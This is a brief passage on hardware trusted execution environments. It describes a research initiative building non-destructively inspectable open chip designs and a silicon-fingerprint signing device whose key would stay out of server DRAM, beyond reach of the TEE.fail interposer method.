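The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, aims to allow independent checks through open chip designs that inspectors can examine without destroying the chip. It is also developing a signing device that regenerates its key from tiny manufacturing differences in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. If that key never entered the server's DRAM, an interposer could not extract it with TEE.fail's method. According to *Physical integrity*, the signing device alone is a four-year project.
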